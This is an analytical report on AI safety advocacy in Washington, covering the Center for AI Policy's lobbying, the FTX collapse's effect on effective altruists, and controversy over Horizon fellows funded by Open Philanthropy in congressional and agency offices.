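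Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation generally has to register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter (the threshold since 2025) and has at least one paid lobbyist. A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the organisation on lobbying. Unpaid volunteers don't count. Registered groups report their lobbyists, subjects and spending every quarter, but usually not their donors. A volunteer group that hires its first full-time lobbyist could easily have to register without realising it.

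### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

CAIP is the best-documented case of beginners lobbying Congress about catastrophic AI risk, though nearly all the documents come from people who worked there or wanted it to survive.

Before going to Washington, Akash consulted 10 to 20 people working on AI governance. Several were in favour, and one prominent figure asked Akash not to go. Rumours later spread that Akash had consulted no one. Thomas Larsen, who was starting CAIP, tried to avoid similar rumours by circulating his reasoning in writing. Akash also introduced him to several sympathetic staffers. Akash and hath write that Akash thought fears about inept newcomers were reasonable, but that people in Washington were too dismissive of new efforts and gave too little specific advice.

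CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and most of the volunteers left soon after. Larsen left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could become powerful enough before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to write legislation, became executive director, though he had never run an organisation. For much of the time, he also hired the staff and wrote the funding applications.

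At the time of an early interview, *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, Green-Lowe and his colleague Jakub Kraus had met more than 50 staffers and were still drafting their main bill. CAIP published the bill in April 2024 as the Responsible AI Act. It proposed a licensing system in which a new government office could block the release of a dangerous model. It also covered legal liability, the tracking of large purchases of AI chips, and emergency powers. In April 2025 CAIP revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, making it rely more on private auditors and less on officials.

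Green-Lowe names no member who agreed to introduce either version. He defends the bill as a plan for Congress to use after a disaster, comparing it to the laws that followed the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. He thinks the movement wasted an opening in spring 2023 because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network to support one. This is a reasonable argument for having a draft ready, but it also means almost no outcome before a disaster could have shown the strategy to be wrong.

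By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 congressional meetings with an average of about six full-time staff. Green-Lowe says it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings over seven quarters would cover only about 58 people, so he must have meant either a fairly small group or a much faster pace near the end.

The best evidence that policymakers took CAIP seriously is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft legislation. The changes included giving a safety office more power, protecting its officials' financial independence and assigning new duties to an agency that could carry them out. Politeness could explain a friendly meeting much more easily than a change to a draft bill. But Green-Lowe doesn't name the offices, saying this would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed.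 Three other offices quoted CAIP's support in press releases for their bills, which is easier to verify but required much less of them.

In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a single half-hour call, and Green-Lowe hired people as fast as he could find suitable ones. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned CAIP down. Some said they had more promising options or had lost faith in politics as a way of making AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. Green-Lowe says nobody gave him a specific criticism. By May CAIP had $150,000 left, barely more than a month's costs, and it closed soon afterwards.

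A former employee who looked into CAIP's closure concluded that the organization's own mistakes had mattered more than he first thought. Several people told him that CAIP had hired too quickly, leaving some staff in the wrong jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Disagreements about strategy had then weakened its lobbying and contributed to two founding members leaving. But nobody he spoke to thought that CAIP had done more harm than good, and he was convinced that its mistakes hadn't damaged the reputation of other AI safety groups.

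He may be right, but critics had little reason to tell a former employee that his organisation had hurt the cause. Staffers who thought so would probably have said nothing, as Akash acknowledged about the 2023 meetings. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal for donations wrote that major funders often have private information and strong reasons not to publish criticism, so smaller donors should worry if all of them refuse to give. But the funders might have relied on the same few rumours, or on the founder's departure, which Green-Lowe suspects was given too much weight.

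Inexperience probably explains CAIP's slow start and some of its management problems, though people who know Congress well can hire badly too. It doesn't explain CAIP's end as well, since by then its three government relations staff each had at least ten years of experience on Capitol Hill. The people whose conduct demonstrably changed were donors. There is no public evidence that any congressional office stopped listening to CAIP, or stopped listening to other groups because of CAIP.

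### What experience and connections are worth

Two studies of professional lobbyists help separate the value of knowing how Congress works from the value of knowing people there. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen tracked former congressional staffers who had become lobbyists. When the senator they used to work for left office, the revenue they brought in fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

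A lobbyist still knows how a markup works after a senator retires, so the lost revenue almost certainly reflects the lost connection. Clients presumably paid the other 76 percent for everything else, including expertise and contacts in other offices. Revenue also measures what clients will pay, and they may be wrong about what sways Congress.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) compared connections and expertise in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* When a politician moved to a committee that covered different subjects, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to change subjects too. This suggests that many lobbyists were selling access, since a health specialist would have little reason to start lobbying on defence just because one legislator had changed committees. But the researchers also found a group of issue specialists whom politicians of both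 parties listened to. Connections earned lobbyists a more consistent premium than expertise did.

A newcomer can learn the committee system in a week, but building a working relationship with a senator takes years. Hiring former staffers helps, though their connections may lose value over time. One of CAIP's lobbyists had worked for Representative John Mica, who lost his seat in 2016, and another for Representative Anna Eshoo, who retired at the start of 2025. The drop in revenue after a member left office was smaller for lobbyists connected to House members, about 10 percent in an earlier version of the 2012 study, and both of CAIP's lobbyists had other experience. Still, a donor who judges lobbyists by their years on Capitol Hill could overestimate how much access they have.

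Newcomers who understand AI well can offer technical knowledge in return. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a growing gap in 2026 between what politicians and their staff know about AI and what they need to know to regulate it well, and a particular shortage of technical talent on the right. The specialists in the 2014 study were professional lobbyists who concentrated on a few subjects, so the finding may not apply to a computer scientist visiting for the first time. That person would probably do best to go with someone the relevant committee's staff already trust, and to answer the technical questions.

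## The collapse of FTX and its effect on AI safety advocates

When Sam Bankman-Fried arrived in Washington, he had hardly more political experience than the volunteers who founded the Center for AI Policy, but he had enough money to hire experienced people. He lobbied mainly about pandemics and cryptocurrency, and very little about AI. His downfall still affected AI safety advocates because they belonged to the same movement and some of their funding came from him.

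### Bankman-Fried's political operation

Bankman-Fried took up effective altruism as a student at MIT. He worked as a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research, and in 2019 started FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. He said he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away, and FTX used this in its marketing. Stars and Stripes (2022) describes a billboard in Washington's main railway station with his photograph and the words "I'm in on crypto to make a global impact for good." By then he was the second-biggest Democratic donor of the 2022 midterms.

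Sam Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabe, who had answered constituents' letters for a congressman, ran the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics. Diamond estimates in *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention* that the brothers and their network spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention from October 2021. The group employed at least 26 lobbyists, including a former aide to Senator Joe Manchin. A well-known pandemic expert told Diamond that the brothers seemed sincere but had no clear goals.

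They wanted Congress to spend $30 billion on preventing pandemics. The journalist Theodore Schleifer wrote in 2022 that this effort had "basically failed", since the main spending bill had included nothing close to that amount before Manchin blocked it. By one second-hand account, a former senior Biden official said the White House couldn't fight effectively for the money because voters weren't demanding it. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain this defeat well, because the lobbyists were professionals and the main obstacle was probably weak public demand.

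The brothers were more clearly naive in mixing their lobbying on cryptocurrency and pandemics. In October 2022 Bankman-Fried invited half a dozen Democratic Senate aides to the pandemic group's $3.3 million townhouse and lobbied them for a bill on cryptocurrency exchanges. According to Stars and Stripes, Gabe then stopped by and thanked the aides for their support on pandemics. People in Washington already suspected that the pandemic work was a way to win favours for FTX, so a careful lobbyist would have kept the two causes apart.

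### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

The brothers' super PAC, Protect Our Future, backed Democrats who had promised to work on pandemics. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which compiles campaign filings, shows that the PAC had spent $24.2 million on congressional races by August 2022. It spent 43 percent of this supporting Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon.

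Flynn grew up poor in rural Oregon and went to Yale Law School. He had studied the risks of AI at a research group in Britain and helped write a pandemic plan that reached the White House. He had never run for office and had voted in only two elections since turning 18. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?*, found no sign that Flynn and Bankman-Fried had ever spoken, but they moved in the same small circle. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who made biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy and had once been Flynn's boss, urged readers of the EA Forum to give Flynn the legal maximum of $5,800. He wrote little about Oregon, arguing instead that readers should donate if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million in donations.

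Local Democrats were angry about the money. In April the House Majority PAC, which is close to the party's leaders in Congress and rarely takes sides in primaries, bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. Six of his rivals condemned the purchase in a joint statement, and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon called it "flat-out wrong". Ruben Gallego, who chaired the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, objected that the party was passing over a strong Latina candidate, state representative Andrea Salinas. Rivals suspected that Bankman-Fried had promised to donate to the PAC in return. Filings later showed that he gave it $6 million that election cycle, which makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove there was a deal.

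Some of the money was also hard to trace. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) reports that a super PAC created to support Asian Americans in politics spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Federal reporting rules didn't require the super PAC to name its donor until after the primary, and the donor turned out to be Protect Our Future.

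In the last week, Protect Our Future spent $935,705 attacking Salinas. She won with about 38 percent of the vote, and Flynn came second of nine with about 19 percent. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) calculates that his campaign and its outside supporters spent $1,217 for each vote he received, compared with $101 for Salinas. It also lists mistakes a local politician would probably have avoided. Flynn never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he offended environmentalists by criticising protections for the spotted owl.

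Beginners weren't responsible for all of this. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* notes that Democratic operatives ran Protect Our Future, and the House Majority PAC was as experienced as any group in the party. The candidate and his main donor were newcomers, and the professionals apparently either didn't warn them how the money would look or couldn't persuade them.

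Effective altruists disagreed about what to learn from Carrick Flynn's congressional campaign. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid* argues that second place was a respectable result for someone with no local allies and little practice, and that an earlier start would have improved his chances. Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the area, replied that much of the forum's discussion lacked basic awareness of what the campaign had looked like locally. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* recommends trying to influence existing officials instead of electing effective altruists. At least one donor regretted giving because they thought yet another advertisement might have lost Flynn votes.

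The primary left people now in Congress with a reason to think badly of the movement. Salinas won the seat that November, Merkley is still a senator, and Gallego has since become one. But they objected to a billionaire and their own party's leaders interfering in a primary, and Flynn had campaigned on pandemics and jobs, so their anger is weak evidence that they doubted AI risk.

### The fraud and the recovery of the money

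On 6 November 2022 the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that he was selling a large holding of FTX's own digital token, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't pay them because it had let Alameda use about $8 billion of their deposits, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

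Training in how to deal with policymakers would not have prevented any of this, or the illegal part of his political spending. Two of his senior colleagues, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions, which included giving company money under their own names. Puck's *Inside S.B.F.'s Woke Shit Influence Scheme* describes how a super PAC that had seemed to have no money put more than $1 million into a Vermont primary. The candidate the money was meant to defeat had no idea who was paying. Hiding the source of money takes some political knowledge, so this looks more like dishonesty than inexperience.

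A fairer criticism of the movement is that its leaders should have known better than to promote Bankman-Fried. TIME reported in March 2023 that several of them had heard complaints about his honesty and management at Alameda as early as 2018. Nobody is known to have told them that he was stealing from customers, and professional investors who put more than $1.8 billion into FTX missed the fraud too. But the complaints gave these leaders more reason to be careful than most investors had, and they continued to treat him as a model donor.

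Politicians and charities then had to decide what to do with Sam Bankman-Fried's money. The main Democratic Party committees set aside over $1 million to return. In February 2023 FTX's new managers wrote to politicians asking for the rest, and warned that passing a donation on to charity wouldn't cancel the claim. A bankrupt company can often recover gifts it made shortly before it failed, on the grounds that the money should have gone to its creditors.

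The same rule threatened AI safety groups that had taken grants from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main charitable fund for long-term risks. The fund had started in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and AI was one of its priorities. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022). Groups waiting for grants faced budget shortfalls, and those that had already received the money might have to give it back.

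The sums were large for such a small field. The Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping advanced AI under human control, chose to return a $1.25 million grant. In 2023 FTX's managers investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $27 million. Grantees outside the movement also had to decide whether to keep the money. ProPublica (2022) announced that it would return the $1.6 million it had received for reporting on pandemics. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* reports that Stanford University had taken down its announcement of a $1.5 million grant.

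Open Philanthropy said it might help groups that had lost funding. But it paused most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which included AI, while it decided how selective it now had to be. The collapse probably made advocates more dependent on Open Philanthropy in the long run. A group it turned down had one fewer large donor to try, which was a serious problem for the Center for AI Policy in 2025.

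FTX's largest financial link to AI was its investment of about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. The bankruptcy managers sold the stake two years later for roughly $1.3 billion, which went toward repaying creditors.

### How suspicion reached people who had never met him

The suspicion spread in stages, beginning with groups that had taken Sam Bankman-Fried's money. A journalist or staffer could reasonably ask what these groups had known about him, and the groups had to answer while their lawyers were probably advising them to say little.

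The scandal then reached people who merely shared a label with Bankman-Fried. Less than a week after the bankruptcy, *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (Tiku, 2022), in the Washington Post, examined effective altruism as a whole. Bankman-Fried had invited this by presenting his business as an expression of the movement's ideas. Advocates who had never received money from FTX now had to explain that earning money to give away did not mean stealing it.

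Eventually writers could bring up Sam Bankman-Fried without claiming that he had any connection to the person they were criticising. In November 2023, two weeks after his conviction, OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and much of the coverage used Bankman-Fried to introduce the movement. That autumn, reporters had also begun to examine the movement's funding of fellows in Washington.

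The studies of shared labels would predict this kind of spillover, but the label can't explain everything. Bankman-Fried was also a major Democratic donor, and voters didn't conclude that other Democrats were frauds. One reason may be that most people already knew many Democrats, whereas he was the first effective altruist many of them had heard of. They were like the staffer in the earlier illustration who has had only two past contacts, so a single bad one matters a great deal.

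### Whether policymakers took AI risk less seriously

The best evidence of harm would be a legislator or staffer admitting that FTX had led them to discount a warning about AI. Few people would say so on the record, so most of the evidence is indirect. It suggests that any effect in the first year was small compared with other factors.

Official interest in AI risk rose sharply within six months of the bankruptcy. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. When Akash met with congressional staffers that spring, many were curious about the subject, even though the meetings were part of a project run by the Center for AI Safety, an FTX grantee. But the grant got little press attention until October, so the meetings are weak evidence of how staffers would have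 reacted to it.

The main cause of the surge was almost certainly ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. This makes the effect of FTX very hard to measure, since officials might have listened even more closely if the best-known donor to the cause hadn't just been arrested. But the surge does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the scandal made officials in Washington stop listening to warnings about AI.

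Pandemic policy offers a better test, because Bankman-Fried had lobbied on it directly and ChatGPT had nothing to do with it. Six weeks after the bankruptcy, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a large spending bill. The act created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, though it provided far less than the $30 billion the brothers had wanted. Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, had been working on it for more than a year, so it had a reputation separate from his. Congress never passed the cryptocurrency bill he supported, and Stars and Stripes reports that critics called for a pause on it as soon as FTX failed. He was that bill's best-known supporter, and his own company stood to gain from it. These are only two bills, and they differed in other ways, but they suggest that a cause can survive a donor's disgrace if legislators already have their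 own reasons to support it.

The association has long outlasted the scandal. AFP reported in November 2026 that the collapse had badly damaged effective altruism and that the movement was growing again. By then the Trump administration's campaign against the movement had brought Bankman-Fried back into the debate. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* summarises an essay in which Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, used Bankman-Fried's case to warn that talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest. The New Republic, criticising the movement from the left, also treats him as an example of how effective altruism's ideas can excuse the pursuit of wealth and power, though it accepts that many effective altruists fund worthy projects.

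Some of these attacks exaggerate a real connection. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, is right about the financial link, since FTX was a large early investor in Anthropic. But an investor's fraud has no bearing on whether Anthropic's warnings are true. The Stanford Review links an organiser of the July 2026 letter to Bankman-Fried because he had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. He worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, more than a year after the fund's staff resigned in November 2022.

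## Outside-funded fellows and staff in Washington

Sam Bankman-Fried's lobbyists had to ask congressional staff for meetings, while fellows funded partly by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) worked inside the offices. Horizon runs the best-known fellowship in AI policy. Its fellows are often new to politics, but most criticism has been about where their pay comes from.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

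Horizon began in 2022 as a project inside Open Philanthropy, which housed it for one round because its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had never run a nonprofit. It then became a separate charity. Zwetsloot had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that people who understood AI kept failing to get policy jobs because they had no policy experience.

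Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the terms for fellows starting in 2027. Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid test, and doesn't ask for policy experience. From January to March, fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they apply to host offices. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but each fellow decides which hosts to approach and which offer to take. Horizon then pays the fellow's salary, and the host directs all the work.

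| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow (new for 2027) | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Every fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so the least experienced people don't enter government offices. In 2023 the salaries were $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for most others. Zwetsloot said then that he wanted to pay enough that money wouldn't deter people, but not so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. A fellow on $130,000 still earns considerably more than most legislative assistants.

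The Horizon Institute for Public Service counts more than 100 current and former fellows, and says over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Fellows have worked at the Senate Commerce Committee, the State Department and, according to Rutgers University, the White House and the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). Horizon has added a faster programme that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices. Its January 2026 job advert, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, describes a part-time programme that offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 each to people seeking AI policy work.

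### Why offices take fellows

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff increasingly come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. The government employs few of the people who could help them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, says fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government. AI companies pay far more, and offices without their own expert rely on those companies' briefings. A fellow costs the office nothing, and a bad placement ends within a year or so.

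Horizon copied an established model. Travis Moore, who had spent six years on a House Democrat's staff, founded TechCongress because he felt "increasingly underwater" whenever technology came up. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, and that Moore based it on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Its fellowship generally requires a doctorate and covers every field of science. Scientific societies pay for most of its fellows in Congress, while federal agencies usually pay for the ones they host.

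Horizon differs from the older programmes because it concentrates on AI and biotechnology and started with a single large donor that had strong views about the dangers of both. But they aren't completely separate, as Impala's grant data page, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS.

An office can also train the staff it already has. Hammond's think tank runs a fellowship in AI policy for mid-career conservatives who work in Congress or the administration. This avoids concerns about outside groups paying staff salaries, but not about who chooses the curriculum.

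### The rules on outside pay

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 covers temporary assignments to executive agencies but not to the personal offices of members of Congress. The House and Senate have their own rules. Press accounts of Horizon nevertheless usually cite the Act as the law that lets a charity pay someone to work in Congress.

Under House ethics guidance, a fellow's duties shouldn't benefit the sponsoring organisation, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the Senate, anyone who works full-time on outside pay for more than ninety days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the outside pay lasts more than four weeks, the supervisor must report who is paying and how much. Fellows on assignment to an agency are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars officials from working on particular matters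 that affect their own finances or their employer's.

These rules handle a funder's financial interests much better than its policy views. If a chipmaker paid a fellow who then drafted a subsidy for chips, the company would obviously benefit. A foundation that fears AI catastrophe earns nothing when Congress passes a testing requirement, and it is unclear whether getting a law it wanted counts as a benefit.

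### What Politico reported in October 2023

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* drew wide attention to Horizon. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group.

Where the fellows worked mattered more than how many there were. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI with Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense,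 Homeland Security and State. At least two Horizon fellows appear in photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

Two ethics specialists objected. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC using an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

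Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship didn't pursue policy goals, that Horizon didn't send fellows to particular congressional offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even at the start. He wouldn't say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant.

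The offices mostly answered that senators make their own decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said his fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Rounds's office didn't respond. The Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked largely on policy connected to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, and that it had since hired the fellow full-time.

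Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 described the programme as open to people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. When Politico checked, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained this language.

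The document doesn't contradict the denial outright, because a sceptic can also be interested in catastrophic risk. But a programme can attract like-minded people without asking what they believe, since people already worried about a danger are more likely to apply to work on it. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing on effective altruism's main website still put the programme under "Global catastrophic risks". University careers offices also advertise it, so the applicant pool extends beyond that movement.

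The claims became stronger as others repeated the story. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) said in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, and didn't mention Horizon. Yet Politico had taken much of its information about fellows and their hosts from Horizon's public website.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

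Politico also examined the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the government. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023, he became a trustee of a body that helps govern Anthropic.

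That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final. That explanation is plausible, but a request for secrecy will probably look bad when a reporter obtains the email. Alstott was experienced, and the email doesn't seem to have hurt him with the senators who heard him testify that September. Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

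Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped shape the part of Biden's executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. RAND said it had strict rules against letting funders influence its findings.

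Governments routinely ask think tanks for this kind of help, and reporting requirements had plenty of other supporters. But the same donor was now paying for research at RAND and had helped start a programme that placed fellows in Congress. An official who heard similar advice from RAND and the fellows might reasonably have wondered how independent the two were.

### The disputes at NIST

That December, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the AI Safety Institute. NIST planned to pay outside groups for AI safety research, and the members complained that it hadn't explained how it would choose them. They also wrote that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and hadn't gone through enough criticism from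 experts. The press identified RAND as a likely recipient. NIST said it was considering a competition and had made no decision.

The letter is unusually good evidence of lost credibility because legislators from both parties acted and gave their reasons. Their complaint about the research resembled the blogger's criticism of biosecurity papers that kept leading back to one experiment. The legislators objected to the quality of professional work and the way an agency awarded money, so better-trained fellows wouldn't have prevented the complaint. The committee had a Horizon fellow working on AI only two months earlier, but that didn't shield the field from criticism.

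In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new institute. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise NIST's objectivity. Christiano had helped develop the method OpenAI used to train its models from human feedback, had founded the Alignment Research Center, and had said publicly that AI could well kill most people.

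The Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway in April as the institute's head of AI safety, and no public wave of resignations followed. Few people knew the subject better, so the objection was probably not about his competence. But he was new to government, and NIST's staff depend on a reputation for neutrality built over decades. The objection didn't depend on outside pay either, since he was joining the government's own staff.

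### Conflict of interest

Stretton's rule would stop fellows from working on anything their funder cares about. If it applied to every funder, it would end most fellowships, because charities rarely pay for experts to work in Congress on subjects that don't interest the charity. For example, the health foundation that inspired TechCongress has views on health policy, and its fellows work on health.

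A narrower version would cover only financial interests. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on the company's board. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropy, and Levine said the programme officer had no financial interest in the company. Critics replied that the licensing some grantees favoured might protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors.

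Stretton went too far when he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns away donors who want to influence specific policies, and that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. Still, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic had close enough links that an outsider could reasonably worry, and some effective altruists said so at the time.

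A rule could instead bar a fellow from working on bills that affect a company in which the fellow or a major donor has a stake. That would be easier to defend than Stretton's rule but awkward to apply, because nearly any bill on the most advanced AI affects Anthropic.

Two years later the Washington Examiner looked for signs that fellows had influenced policy. It found that Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. The newspaper focused on restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. A fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls", according to her profile on Horizon's website. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign buyers for top chips.

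The article doesn't show that Banks's fellow had any part in the bill, and his office didn't answer the question. Many security hawks want the same controls for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but the final act left it out. A source close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The article's quotation from Stretton was two years old.

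### Concealment

Skaggs asked for full disclosure, and Horizon largely provided it about the fellows themselves. Its website named them and their hosts, and the host offices knew who was paying them. But an aide in another office who received a draft from a fellow might not have known who was paying that fellow.

Horizon's funding was harder to trace. Zwetsloot described Open Philanthropy in late 2023 as one of several funders, and said its launch grants had given Horizon some time to find others. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The gift was more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent charity.

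Tax filings for 2024 don't show who originally gave most of Horizon's money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors pay into and later recommend grants from. The filing names the organisation that manages the account but not the donor. Such accounts are legal and very common, and donors use them for many reasons, but a staffer can't tell from these records whether Horizon now depends less on one fortune. Horizon could settle the question by publishing each large donor's share of its funding.

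### Crowding out present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, mentioned earlier in connection with Senator Murphy, argued that Congress might seriously consider AI only once. If so, the hours fellows spend on extinction leave less time for the problems that concern other people.

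The fellows' work was more varied than this suggests. Zwetsloot said they worked on subjects including the fairness of AI tools and technology infrastructure in Africa, and one helped run the government's free Covid test programme. The plan that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 doesn't seem to focus mainly on extinction either. The senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, and their plan covered jobs, elections and privacy as well as long-term risk. Civil rights groups were unhappy with it too, mainly because it proposed few firm rules of any kind.

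But nobody knows what the plan would have contained if specialists in discrimination or privacy had held the same positions. Groups concerned with those harms had less money for fellowships, and it is hard for an office to refuse a free expert. Raji's objection is therefore more persuasive as a complaint about who can afford to offer help than as a claim about what the fellows did.

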